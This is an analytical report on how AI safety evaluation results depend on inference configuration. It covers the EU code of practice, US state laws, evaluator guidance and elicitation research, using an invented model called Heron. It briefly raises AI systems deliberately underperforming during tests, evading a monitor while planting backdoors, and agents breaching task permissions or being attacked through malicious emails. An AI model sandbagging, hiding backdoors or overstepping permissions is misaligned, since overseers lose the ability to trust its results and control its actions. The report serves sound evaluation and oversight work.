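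*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has a chapter on safety and security that sets out what these companies should do. The official copy is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

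Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. A company that hasn't signed still has to comply with the act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission focuses its enforcement for companies that have signed on whether they follow the code, so the code's wording matters to them almost as much as a law's would.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. It can also request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

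### Which configurations developers have to test

Although the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, it still covers much of the inference configuration. In recital (b), one of the introductory principles, Samwald and colleagues write that developers should consider the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available at inference time, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

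According to the glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in tools or safeguards as well as training. When developers assess risk, "the model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Heron Chat and Heron Code, the two invented products that share the same weights, could therefore count as two versions of one model, in which case their developer could not assess the chatbot and ignore the coding agent.

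A recital only guides the reading of the rest, but Appendix 3.2 contains a commitment. Developers have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power. The elicitation has to match at least two things:

- what the relevant misusers could achieve;
- the context in which developers expect people to use the model.

The expected context includes products that the developer is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar uses of its own model. If rival coding agents commonly have a web browser, Heron's developer would probably have to test with one before adding it to Heron Code. An intrusion test that used only the chat configuration would satisfy neither requirement.

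The code's definition of elicitation also covers a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. Evaluators should therefore look for the full range of a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. This partly answers the question of how to choose a set-up for an alignment test, which OpenAI's playbook leaves open. But the code gives no method for finding the conditions under which a model behaves worst.

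Under the code, evaluation teams should also get enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. They would then have a good chance of noticing, for example, a stop sequence that cuts off every answer. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must also allow a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the code doesn't specify its size.

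### What developers have to report

Developers that follow the code send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Some provisions tie a safety result to a configuration more firmly than others.

| Provision | What the developer has to do | Strength of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (b) | Consider surrounding software and inference computing power | None by itself |
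| Appendix 3.2 | Match likely misusers and the expected context of use | Determines what to test, but ties nothing by itself |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe the versions on offer and provide the system prompt | Reporting |
| Measure 7.2 | State the foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would fail | Limiting the claim |
| Measure 7.3 | Explain the elicitation and compare scores across versions and test settings | Reporting |
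| Measure 7.6 | Reassess the risks and update the report when something materially undermines the justification | Retesting |
| Appendix 2 | Show that a model is similarly safe to a reference model | Relief from some of these duties |

Measure 7.3 is stricter than STREAM about alternative test conditions. It requires developers to describe how scores compare across evaluation settings, so a company that tested a model with both standard and extended limits could not report only the lower score. A company that tested only one setting would have no comparison to report, but Appendix 3.2 would require it to justify that choice.

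Developers also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would reveal a fault like the one in SecEval, where every request to GPT-5.4 failed, but they are less likely to reveal rarer faults. If a fault affects 10% of answers, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

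Samwald and colleagues don't list temperature, top-p or numerical precision among the things to report. The general duty to explain how evaluators ran each test and elicited the model's capabilities could cover all three, but a developer could argue that it had met the duty without reporting numerical precision. Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" as if there were only one. Heron has two, and companies that use it through an API would write their own.

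Measure 7.2 comes closest to limiting the claim. Under it, Heron's developer might write that its justification would fail if agents could use more than 50 million tokens, or if someone removed the monitor on commands. Because the developer lists only the exceptions, the claim still covers any condition it overlooked, whereas under the scope-of-claim statement proposed for alignment papers, a claim covers only the configurations that the authors name.

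These reports are mainly for the regulator, the AI Office, which receives them unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can leave sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken its safeguards, out of that summary. It could therefore give the AI Office every setting and publish a model card with none of them. A customer might not be able to tell from the summary whether Heron's intrusion result covered an agent with a browser.

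### When developers have to update a report

Under Measure 7.6, developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The examples Samwald and colleagues give include extra training, new tools, more inference computing power, and new uses of the model in other products. If Heron's developer gave Heron Code a web browser and raised its budget from 5 million to 50 million tokens, it would make two of these changes.

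Neither change would automatically make the report out of date, because that depends on how the change affects the justification. If the developer had already tested Heron with a browser and 50 million tokens, the justification could stand. The code therefore gives developers a reason to test a range of configurations before release. It also avoids the objection that a duty to retest would delay fixes, since closing a hole in a filter would not normally undermine a safety case and the developer could do it the same day.

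The timing depends on who makes the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change, though it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. If a customer builds a much better scaffold for Heron, the customer can start using it at once, and the developer has to respond within a reasonable time after finding out.

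A report can also need an update when nobody has changed the product. Suppose researchers publish a new way to summarise an agent's earlier work, and it lets models like Heron finish intrusions they used to abandon. The old result would still be correct for the old scaffold, but the developer could no longer use it to argue that Heron was safe. Better evaluation methods, serious incidents and near misses can also make an update necessary.

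Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. The trigger points can depend on time, user access, inference computing power or other factors. For example, Heron's developer could run automated tests every time the largest available token budget doubled. Developers must also update the report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe.

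The weak point is the word "materially", which the glossary doesn't define. Unlike the FDA's guidance on tablets, the code sets no numerical limits for changes, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own change is material.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 lets developers avoid some of this work by comparing a model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

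Samwald and colleagues set three tests for the new model:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in tools, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

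A developer whose model passes for a given risk does not have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model for that risk or give outsiders free access for research on it. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer does not have to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer may also be able to skip the public summary.

For comparisons between models, the code treats each version as a separate model, so a developer could use this route for a new configuration with the same weights. Rewording the greeting in Heron Chat would probably pass all three tests. Adding a browser to Heron Code would probably fail the third, even if the agent's benchmark scores stayed the same, because the developer would know that the agent had gained a new way to act.

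The second test depends almost entirely on the margin. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable versions on ten independent benchmarks, and each version is equally likely to score higher on any one of them. Without a margin, the new version would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. The code doesn't specify a margin or require the developer to set one before seeing the results.

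If developers took "margin of error" to mean ordinary statistical uncertainty, small tests would be easier to pass than large ones. With 10% churn, two standard errors come to 6.3 percentage points on 100 questions but only 0.6 points on 10,000. Developers would then have an incentive to choose short benchmarks, the same kind of incentive that drug regulators removed when they began to demand proof of equivalence. However, the code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. The more natural reading is that a noisy test should make a model harder to approve. A non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance would satisfy that instruction.

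The benchmark test is also one-sided, because it counts a lower score as safer. That makes sense when testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but a lower score is little evidence of whether the model deceives its users. Changes in tendencies are covered mainly by the third test, which concerns *known* differences, and a developer that had not looked for changes in deception might not know of any. The developer's duty to consider what it could reasonably foresee gives some protection, but less than a direct comparison of behaviour would.

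A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe" apparently has not. This seems to make long chains of comparisons harder to build, so small declines in safety could not easily add up. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. But the exception for models from before July 2025 allows a comparison with a model that nobody assessed under the code.

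### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish this information in a model card or system card.

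The statute doesn't mention decoding settings, system prompts, scaffolds or token budgets, so a developer can summarise its results without reporting them. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore be open to challenge if it tested its model only as a chatbot and then announced that the model could not attack critical infrastructure. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

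A developer has to publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The law doesn't define this phrase, but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Retraining Heron could clearly qualify. Adding a browser to Heron Code leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer could plausibly decide that it had changed the product and not the model. In the EU, the developer would at least have to consider whether the browser undermined its earlier safety case.

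The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger provision. It would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. That would have been difficult without recording most of the inference configuration, although developers would not have had to publish the records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law.

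### What official guidance adds

The most specific official advice on settings is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide published by Singapore's AI safety institute. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It advises them to document:

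- temperature, top-p and similar sampling settings, with reasons for the choices;
- reasoning effort;
- the company that served the model, and any known details such as quantization;
- whether safeguards were on or off, and any attempts to get around them.

The advice on serving details fills a gap in the voluntary reporting schemes. Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the exact version of the test code. To catch a provider serving a faulty or reduced copy of a model, they should compare early results with the developer's scores. This check works best if the developer has published its settings, because otherwise evaluators can't tell a bad copy from a different configuration.

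The guide warns evaluators against tuning prompts on the questions they use for the final score, since a prompt that happens to suit those questions would make the model look better than it is. As a rough starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, and notes that evaluators with a large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning. This split leaves fewer questions for comparing two configurations, so the comparison needs a wider margin. With 10% churn, 1,000 questions are enough for a one-sided test with a margin of about 2.5 points, but the 250 left after tuning would need a margin of about 5 points.

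The guide does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's tendencies, though many of its practices also apply to agents. Scaffolds, filters and system prompts tend to matter most in the tests it leaves out. The guide is therefore most useful for question-and-answer tests of capability, where evaluators have the fewest settings to record.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives broader advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report the model version, temperature, and system and user prompts, and give readers enough detail to repeat the test or see how it relates to their own use. It also recommends describing the context of use. For instance, a test of one ordinary question doesn't represent an attacker who asks for the same thing in hundreds of ways.

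ISED also recommends that evaluators limit their claims by saying where their results may not generalise. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. That interval applies to similar questions but not to another system prompt or scaffold, so a reader could not use it to predict the score in a new configuration.

ISED distinguishes between three audiences for sensitive details, namely the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For example, an evaluator could tell the public that it had tried to get around Heron's safeguards, but share the successful prompts only with Heron's developer and a government institute. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or hold back better methods.

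In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the practices include documenting test settings, sharing details and qualifying claims.

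The Princeton researchers argued that a single score in one configuration leaves out too much. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs for each task, and found that agents often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Many agents handled technical faults such as timeouts well but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Princeton University therefore asked NIST to recommend that evaluators report how much results vary between runs and how they change when the prompts or environment change. Such results would give readers some evidence about similar configurations, which a list of settings can't provide.

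NIST is also preparing templates for public documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft, came out in July, and NIST accepted comments until 16 September for a revision that may be the last. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had proposed covering only datasets and models, although the original topic could have included whole systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how the parts of a system interact (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). It asked NIST to commit at least to covering systems in future work. A template limited to datasets and models might have no obvious place for the command line that separates Heron Code from Heron Chat.

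## Can a result be tied to a configuration when users and attackers choose their own?

Describing its test settings in full does not give a developer control over how other people run the model. API customers write their own system prompts and scaffolds, and anyone who holds the weights can change every setting and remove every filter. Heron's developer might report that Heron could not break into a network with 5 million tokens and no browser, but an attacker can supply 50 million tokens and a browser. Readers can therefore learn little about the danger from a reassuring result under the developer's settings, however exactly the report describes them.

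In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain by changing a model's configuration. They list five things an attacker can vary: the number of attempts, the number of steps in each attempt, the prompt, the scaffold's workflow, and the weights, by training the model further on its own successes. With the equivalent of eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, and no outside help, such changes improved an open coding model's results on simple hacking puzzles by more than 40% over its starting level. Wei and colleagues also compared seven earlier evaluations, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and two government institutes. None varied anything beyond the number of attempts and steps.

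The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students and allowed free retries. A real login page may lock an account after a few failures, so the 40% doesn't apply directly to attacks on real networks. But a serious attacker would use far more than eight chip-hours.

### What the developer still controls

In a closed product such as Heron Chat, the developer sets the system prompt, tools, token limit and filters, and users choose only what to type and how often to try. Results under those settings also apply to attackers if the testers were as skilled and persistent as the attackers. The developer's control is still incomplete, because a user can do a scaffold's job by hand, repeatedly copying commands from the chat into a real terminal and pasting back the output.

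Customers who use a model through a programming interface choose the prompt, scaffold, tools and most of the budget. The developer keeps the weights and can filter requests, cap tokens and close accounts. It gives up more control if it lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that Google's cloud platform let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove.

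Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a reply that covers both cases. It treats a red team (people who attack a system to test it) as a stand-in for the real attackers. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is an upper limit on what they can do. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the red team can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so the developer reruns the tests from time to time to account for new methods. The argument requires the weights to stay on the developer's servers, so that the developer can respond if a new test goes badly.

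Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how it is run. Users can switch off filters and train away refusals, and no red team can match what the whole research community could try over several years. A result under the developer's settings is therefore almost no evidence that the model won't be misused, though it can still inform honest users who run the model with the recommended settings. The problem also affects closed models indirectly, because attackers can wait for an open model to catch up. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models lag by four to eight months.

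Developers have as little control over stolen weights as over published ones. Stolen weights may even be more dangerous, since a thief could take a version from before safety training, but fewer people would have them, and the thief might lack the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues argue that companies should guard their scaffolds as well as their weights. If a scaffold suits only one model, a thief needs both to get the full performance, but a leaked scaffold that suits many models would improve the performance of all of them.

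### Matching the set-up to the claim

Only some safety results are claims about what attackers can do, but the objection assumes that they all are. OpenAI's playbook recommends a different set-up for each of three kinds of claim. The last column of the table adds what each kind of result must therefore specify.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | What the result has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The model can or can't do a task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have | The upper limits of what evaluators tried |
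| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring, budget and scaffolds | Every setting, since any difference could explain the gap |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack by a stated kind of adversary | The exact safeguards, and the attackers' skill and budget |

Claims about capability are usually better tested with stronger settings than the product's. If evaluators gave Heron better tools and a larger budget than any likely attacker has, the attacker's choice of configuration matters much less, because most choices would produce a weaker agent. The result covers everything up to the stated limits, so it doesn't need to be tied to one exact configuration, and a customer who runs Heron with weaker tools or a smaller budget can rely on it.

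A comparison must be tied much more closely to a configuration, because a buyer wants to know which of two models does better under the same conditions. Attackers matter little here. Gundlach and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, warn that a model in 20th place with one scaffold could come third with another. They advise leaderboard designers to use the scaffold that customers will run or, if they want to know the models' limits, to try several and take each model's best score. OpenAI adds that evaluators who tune the scaffold separately for each model should label the result as a comparison of systems.

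Safeguard tests need to be tied closely only to the defences being tested. The report should describe Heron's filters and monitors exactly, but the testers should be free to attack in any way their budget allows. If the attacks were fixed too, the test would show only that certain defences stop certain requests.

OpenAI's scheme leaves out alignment. In alignment, scaffolds that support longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators have to watch for. Unlike with misuse, the concern is what the model does for customers who mean no harm, so their settings matter more than an attacker's, and the developer can't list them all.

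Redwood Research describes a method that turns part of this question into one about capability. Suppose the developer wants to know whether Heron Code will plant backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in customers' software. A red team instructs the model to try, leaves the monitor on and counts the backdoors the monitor misses, rather than waiting to see whether the model plants any unprompted. If the monitor misses almost none, customers have some protection whatever their system prompts lead the model to attempt. The method can't estimate how often Heron would misbehave on its own, and a model that deliberately underperformed during the test would make the monitor look better than it is. It also doesn't cover harms that no monitor checks for, such as subtly biased advice.

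### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation FAR.AI, propose that developers test each model at least twice, once without safeguards to find out what it can do and once with safeguards to find out what it will do for someone who asks. Testing without safeguards approximates the worst case, in which an attacker gets past all of them. Testing with safeguards gives only a lower limit on the harm, because attackers may find methods that the testers missed. Different combinations of the two results suggest different decisions.

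| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Low risk, perhaps even with downloadable weights | Release may be acceptable, but a stronger model would need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Restricted access may be acceptable if the weights are secure | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and published no results with safeguards on. Google published results only with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5. Meta's public account of its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, and DeepSeek's card for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's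 shorter version, adds that OpenAI had released Deep Research before publishing the system card it had promised. Anthropic's cards from September 2026 are much more explicit about which version each test used.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models would answer. They then rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with at most 15%, a difference that a report on knowledge alone would not have shown.

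*Mind the Mitigation Gap* applies an illustrative limit of 20% compliance, but 39 requests are too few to tell reliably whether a model is under it. A model that complied with five of them (13%) could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

Some people object that one good result is enough, because if Heron can't help build a weapon even without safeguards, its refusals don't affect that risk. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals still shows whether the same methods could protect a more capable model later. This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker one to require it before releasing a harmless model. The case for both results is stronger when a model is dangerous, because the developer then needs one result for its product and another for stolen weights. A version made without safeguards could also be stolen, a risk that Bowen and colleagues accept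 and say careful security can limit. They say their proposal is mainly about misuse and doesn't settle questions of misalignment.

### Improvement after release

Even a test with the strongest available scaffold can go out of date while the weights stay the same. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that people add after the main training run, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. To compare them, they asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with a technique as a plain model trained with *C*′, the gain is

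*C*′ / *C*.

A small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well.

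METR (2024) named two sources of such gains. Developers keep improving a model between rounds of testing, and reckless or malicious outsiders may do so too, particularly if someone steals the weights. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated a gain of roughly tenfold per year, but they stress that this is guesswork. For late 2023, multiplying the gains from their five groups of techniques gives a factor of about 860 million. They reduce this to about 45,000 to account for overlap between techniques, an adjustment whose size they chose largely by intuition.

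More recently, Gundlach and colleagues measured scaffolds directly and found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that this equals about two years of progress in model efficiency. They had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are still improving.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, show that software can improve a scaffold automatically. Their system at Salesforce makes a small edit to the scaffold, runs the agent on real tasks, and keeps the edit if the agent solves something new without losing much of what it could do before. It also combines edits from different versions. With the model's weights fixed, scores on four benchmarks rose by about 17 points on average. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one set of web tasks, where the success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%.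 On a set of 41 terminal tasks that had not been used during the editing, the agent solved 28 instead of 25, a gain of 7.3 points that could partly be luck. The method needs only an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. Wei and colleagues note that attackers usually have one, since they can tell when they have broken in.

It is uncertain how long such gains can last. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) reason in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that fixed weights must eventually impose a ceiling. If quality has a maximum, the gains from successive revisions have to shrink, because their total can't exceed the distance to that maximum. But an agent that levels off with one scaffold may still be below the ceiling and start to improve again with another. The paper proposes testing this by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to its scaffold one at a time, but nobody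 has run the experiment. In a comment on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one reader guesses that the gap between what models can do and what people get out of them has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because training now draws out more of the models' abilities. The commenter is less sure about messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

Developers can leave a safety margin for later gains by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If Heron's developer would not accept a 40% success rate at intrusion, and expects better scaffolds to add 15 percentage points before it replaces the model, it should add safeguards once Heron reaches 25%. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

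Choosing the margin is harder than applying it. A margin of fifteen points would have been at least twice the gain on Zhang and colleagues' terminal tasks, but less than a third of the gain on their web tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% on this point because the framework mentioned improvements after testing but gave little detail on which ones or how the company had forecast them. A developer that hosts its model can start with a modest margin and correct it later, but one that publishes the weights has to choose a margin that will be large enough for as long as anyone uses them.

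### Too many combinations

Suppose customers can run Heron in 6 scaffolds, with 4 reasoning settings, 5 system prompts and 3 sets of tools. That makes 360 configurations, and a choice of 4 temperatures would raise the number to 1,440.

Testing all 360 configurations is realistic for short questions. Sending 5,000 harmful requests to each produces 1.8 million answers, which a developer can collect and grade automatically. For long agent tasks, running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost $10,000 for one configuration and $3.6 million for all 360. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If every configuration were safe and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, about 18 configurations would be wrongly flagged.

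The developer can run far fewer tests by testing Heron with only the simplest set-up and the most generous one, and assuming that results for all the others fall in between. This works if each addition always helps, or always hurts, whatever the other settings are. It fails in the following invented example, which gives Heron's success rates at intrusion.

| | No browser | Browser |
|---|---|---|
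| Simple loop | 10% | 12% |
| Loop with planning and memory | 30% | 22% |

A developer that tested only the top-left and bottom-right cells would conclude that Heron succeeds at most 22% of the time. The true maximum is 30%, and an attacker who tried the better loop with and without the browser would find it. The browser raises the success rate by 2 points in the simple loop but lowers it by 8 in the better one, perhaps because web pages crowd out the agent's notes about the network.

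Real interactions of this kind are common. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which scores models' ideas for scientific research, reports that tool access lowered the average score of the weakest quarter of 28 models by 0.18 points and raised that of the strongest quarter by 0.76. So the most generous configuration does not give every model its highest score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds with five models and found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

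There may not be a single strongest scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), several good scaffolds fixed different mistakes on questions about what other people believe. Between them they fixed 97% of the model's original errors, more than any one did alone. An attacker who can recognise success could try each scaffold in turn. The extremes are even harder to find for alignment, because a scaffold can make one model more sycophantic and another less.

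Software testers often compromise by testing enough configurations that every pair of settings appears together at least once. For Heron, 30 well-chosen configurations are enough. They would include the planning loop without a browser, but with only some of the prompts and reasoning settings, so the tests could still miss a problem that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

The developer can instead sample configurations in proportion to how often customers run them, to estimate how often customers encounter a problem. This suits alignment claims, which are about rates in ordinary work. It is a poor defence against attackers, who can seek out a configuration that almost nobody uses. If one session in 1,000 uses the dangerous configuration, a sample of 100 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including it. A new product has no record of use, so the developer would have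 to start with data from similar products.

### Tested ranges

With these methods, a developer can support a claim about a range of tested settings instead of just one. Heron's developer might say that, with safeguards off, Heron succeeded in at most 12% of intrusion attempts across six named scaffolds, with or without a browser, at up to 50 million tokens. If a customer connects Heron to a company's email system, the result no longer applies, but that doesn't mean the new set-up is dangerous.

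The developer should define the range according to the type of claim. A range for a capability claim needs only upper limits, because less generous settings are rarely more dangerous, although the browser example shows why the developer should also test settings below those limits. A range for a safeguard claim should list the protections that have to stay on. A range for an alignment claim needs both upper and lower limits, because a shorter budget or a plainer prompt could make behaviour worse as easily as better. Any range can include untested budgets and temperatures that lie between tested ones, but scaffolds and tools can't be ordered this way, so the developer has to name the ones it tested.

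The range protects people only if users stay inside it. In Heron Chat, the developer can enforce the token limit and keep the filters on. Through an API, it can enforce some limits and watch for breaches of others. With downloadable weights, it can't enforce any, so a capability claim has to rest on the strongest attack testers could mount, plus a margin for later improvement.

### Disclaiming foreseeable uses

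Tying results to a precise configuration can also give a developer too easy an excuse. Heron's developer could test only the chat version, state correctly that its results cover nothing else, and keep selling access to agent builders. If an agent later caused harm, the developer could cite that statement. The builders could not easily run the missing tests themselves, because they have no version without safeguards to test and may not know how to mount a serious attack.

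A developer should claim no more than it tested, but what it would prefer to claim should not determine what it has to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model and the full system, under intended use and under attack, because testing under either condition alone misses risks. The EU code's requirement that testing match the expected context of use has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues add that US liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable changes to their models.

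"Foreseeable" needs a limit, or the duty would cover anything a customer might build. For ordinary use, the duty could cover what the developer sells, advertises or sees in its own records. For attackers, Wei and colleagues' fixed computing budget is a workable model, since a developer can test what someone could achieve with a stated amount of money and effort. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, similarly covered fine-tuned versions below a set amount of additional training. Under rules like these, Heron's developer could leave an unusual robot controller out of its tested range, but not a web browser that its own manual explained how to connect.

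## Which changes should trigger new tests, and who could check?

Once a developer has defined a tested range, it has to notice when its product leaves that range. Developers change prompts, tools and filters far more often than they release new models, and a server fault can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Google have retested some changed products but not others, and their reasons suggest a possible general rule.

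### New products on an old model

OpenAI often extends an existing card when it builds a new product. OpenAI (2025) published addenda to its o3 card for Codex and for Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* separates protections trained into the model from protections in the product, such as an isolated workspace and limits on network access.

The most detailed example is an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI added it when it launched always-on agents called dots on 29 September, 26 days after releasing the model. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, handles email and recurring work, and often delegates to other agents.

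For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI referred readers back to the main card. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra already had the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, so no scaffold could raise it. It is less convincing for biology, where the model was rated one level below the top.

OpenAI did run new tests of safeguards and alignment. Its filters blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming requests in both dots and Codex. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. The rate of severe misalignment in simulated office work was 0.84% in dots, slightly lower than in Codex. But OpenAI had also put the rules on when dots should ask the user in a stricter place in their instructions, so the comparison is between two whole products and doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

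Some of the most useful results came from tests that OpenAI wrote for the new product. In one, a dot worked through a series of related tasks with different permissions. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. In a typical breach, the dot carried information from one task into an unrelated one. Rerunning only the model's original tests could have missed this increase, which matters for an agent that may receive hundreds of tasks.

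OpenAI also sent dots 16,600 malicious emails, and none succeeded. But the emails came in only 100 separate runs, and emails within a run are not independent. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such runs could still contain a successful attack.

### New models under an old name

A model can change without its name changing. In August 2026 OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Two customers could therefore have been using different weights under the name "GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI retested the new versions and labelled them by month in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which also has scores for two earlier updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult tests.

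| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

In June, GPT-5.5 Instant's launch scores were off by 11 to 22 percentage points. The updates mostly made the model safer, but its self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount in August. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad answers when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

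OpenAI ran these safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose. But ChatGPT's paying users can raise the setting with a slider, and the safety scores don't cover the higher settings.

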